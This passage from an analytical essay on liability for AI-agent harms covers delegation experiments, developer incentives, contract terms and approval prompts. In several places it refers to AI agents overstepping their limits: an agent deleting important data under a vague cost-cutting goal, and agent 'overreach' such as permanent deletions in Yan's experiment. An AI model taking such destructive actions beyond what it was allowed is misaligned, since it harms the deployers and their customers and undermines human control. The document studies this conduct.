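The law may give a different incentive. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer who ignores discoverable signs of risk is in a weaker legal position than a tugboat operator who failed to acquire the means of knowing about a danger. If courts punish developers much more severely for risks they knew about than for risks they didn't, a developer that doesn't intend to fix the risks it finds is legally safer not looking for them. Courts can remove this incentive by treating the failure to run ordinary tests as careless in itself. It is unknown whether any developer has skipped tests for this reason.

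### Vague goals

The best evidence of people changing their behaviour concerns vague goals. In the first die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues, in which 597 people could earn a few cents a roll, fewer people asked a machine for honest reports when their instructions were less explicit:

| How people instructed the machine | Asked for honesty |
|---|---|
| Stated what to report for each roll | About 75% |
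| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The researchers think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without feeling dishonest. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that a vague instruction also reduces blame from others, since participants blamed Henry much less when he asked only for money than when he ordered the hacking. A manager who tells an agent to "cut storage costs" could therefore feel less guilty and attract less blame if the agent deletes something important.

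Vagueness seems to make cheating easier for people who delegate, but people don't seem to delegate for that reason. In a second experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 801 people could choose whether to delegate at all. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Köbis and colleagues also found no evidence that people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

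Reporting die rolls for cents differs greatly from making decisions at a company. Participants faced no lawsuits, and cheating was the easiest way to earn more. Managers, by contrast, often give agents vague goals because they don't know the best method, which is a large part of why they use an agent.

### Why companies may take care anyway

Developers have reasons to prevent harm even if no court would make them pay. In the example, the confirmation step reduces the yearly chance of a deletion by 0.7 percentage points. The developer would add the step even without liability if each deletion cost it more than about $714,000 in lost business. Railway added a delay to its API without a court order. It did so after Crane's widely read post, not after the other customer's similar loss. The timing suggests that publicity mattered, though Railway may have had other reasons.

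However, reputation depends partly on causal judgment. Customers leave the company they think caused the harm, so a vendor that persuades them to blame a "rogue" agent or a careless user also protects its sales.

Deployers can also bargain with developers. If the deployer bears the whole loss, the confirmation step is worth $7,000 a year to it and costs the developer $5,000, so both would gain if the deployer paid the developer $6,000 to add it. When companies understand the risk and can negotiate cheaply, they may agree on the right precautions whatever the liability rule is. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) suggests questions to settle in advance, including who can stop an agent, who can prove what happened and who pays.

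Large customers seem to get better terms. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's terms for individuals include a duty to check the AI's output, while the three enterprise documents they searched do not. But omitting that duty doesn't commit GitHub to paying for damage, and other law may impose the duty anyway. Individuals have less bargaining power. Loyal Agents, a website that compares AI companies' terms, found in April 2026 that the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all put the main risks on users, and that paying for a better plan made no material difference. PocketOS was in a position closer to an individual's than to a large customer's. Its own customers, who had renters waiting at the counter, had no part in its agreements with Cursor or Railway.

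Regulators can require a precaution directly, without deciding who caused a particular accident. They can also act against misleading safety claims, which makes it riskier for a company to advertise strong guardrails while its terms leave users with the risk.

A prompt that moves blame to the approver may still prevent harm. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action let through 40% of the overreach, so they stopped 60%. As the only precaution in the example, a prompt this effective would reduce the expected loss from $20,000 to $8,000, well worth its $5,000 cost. With a narrow credential already in place, it would save only $4,800, slightly less than it cost. Yan's participants were a little more careful about permanently deleting a timesheet, which 35% approved. At that rate the prompt would save $5,200, and a developer that left it out would be careless under Hand's test.
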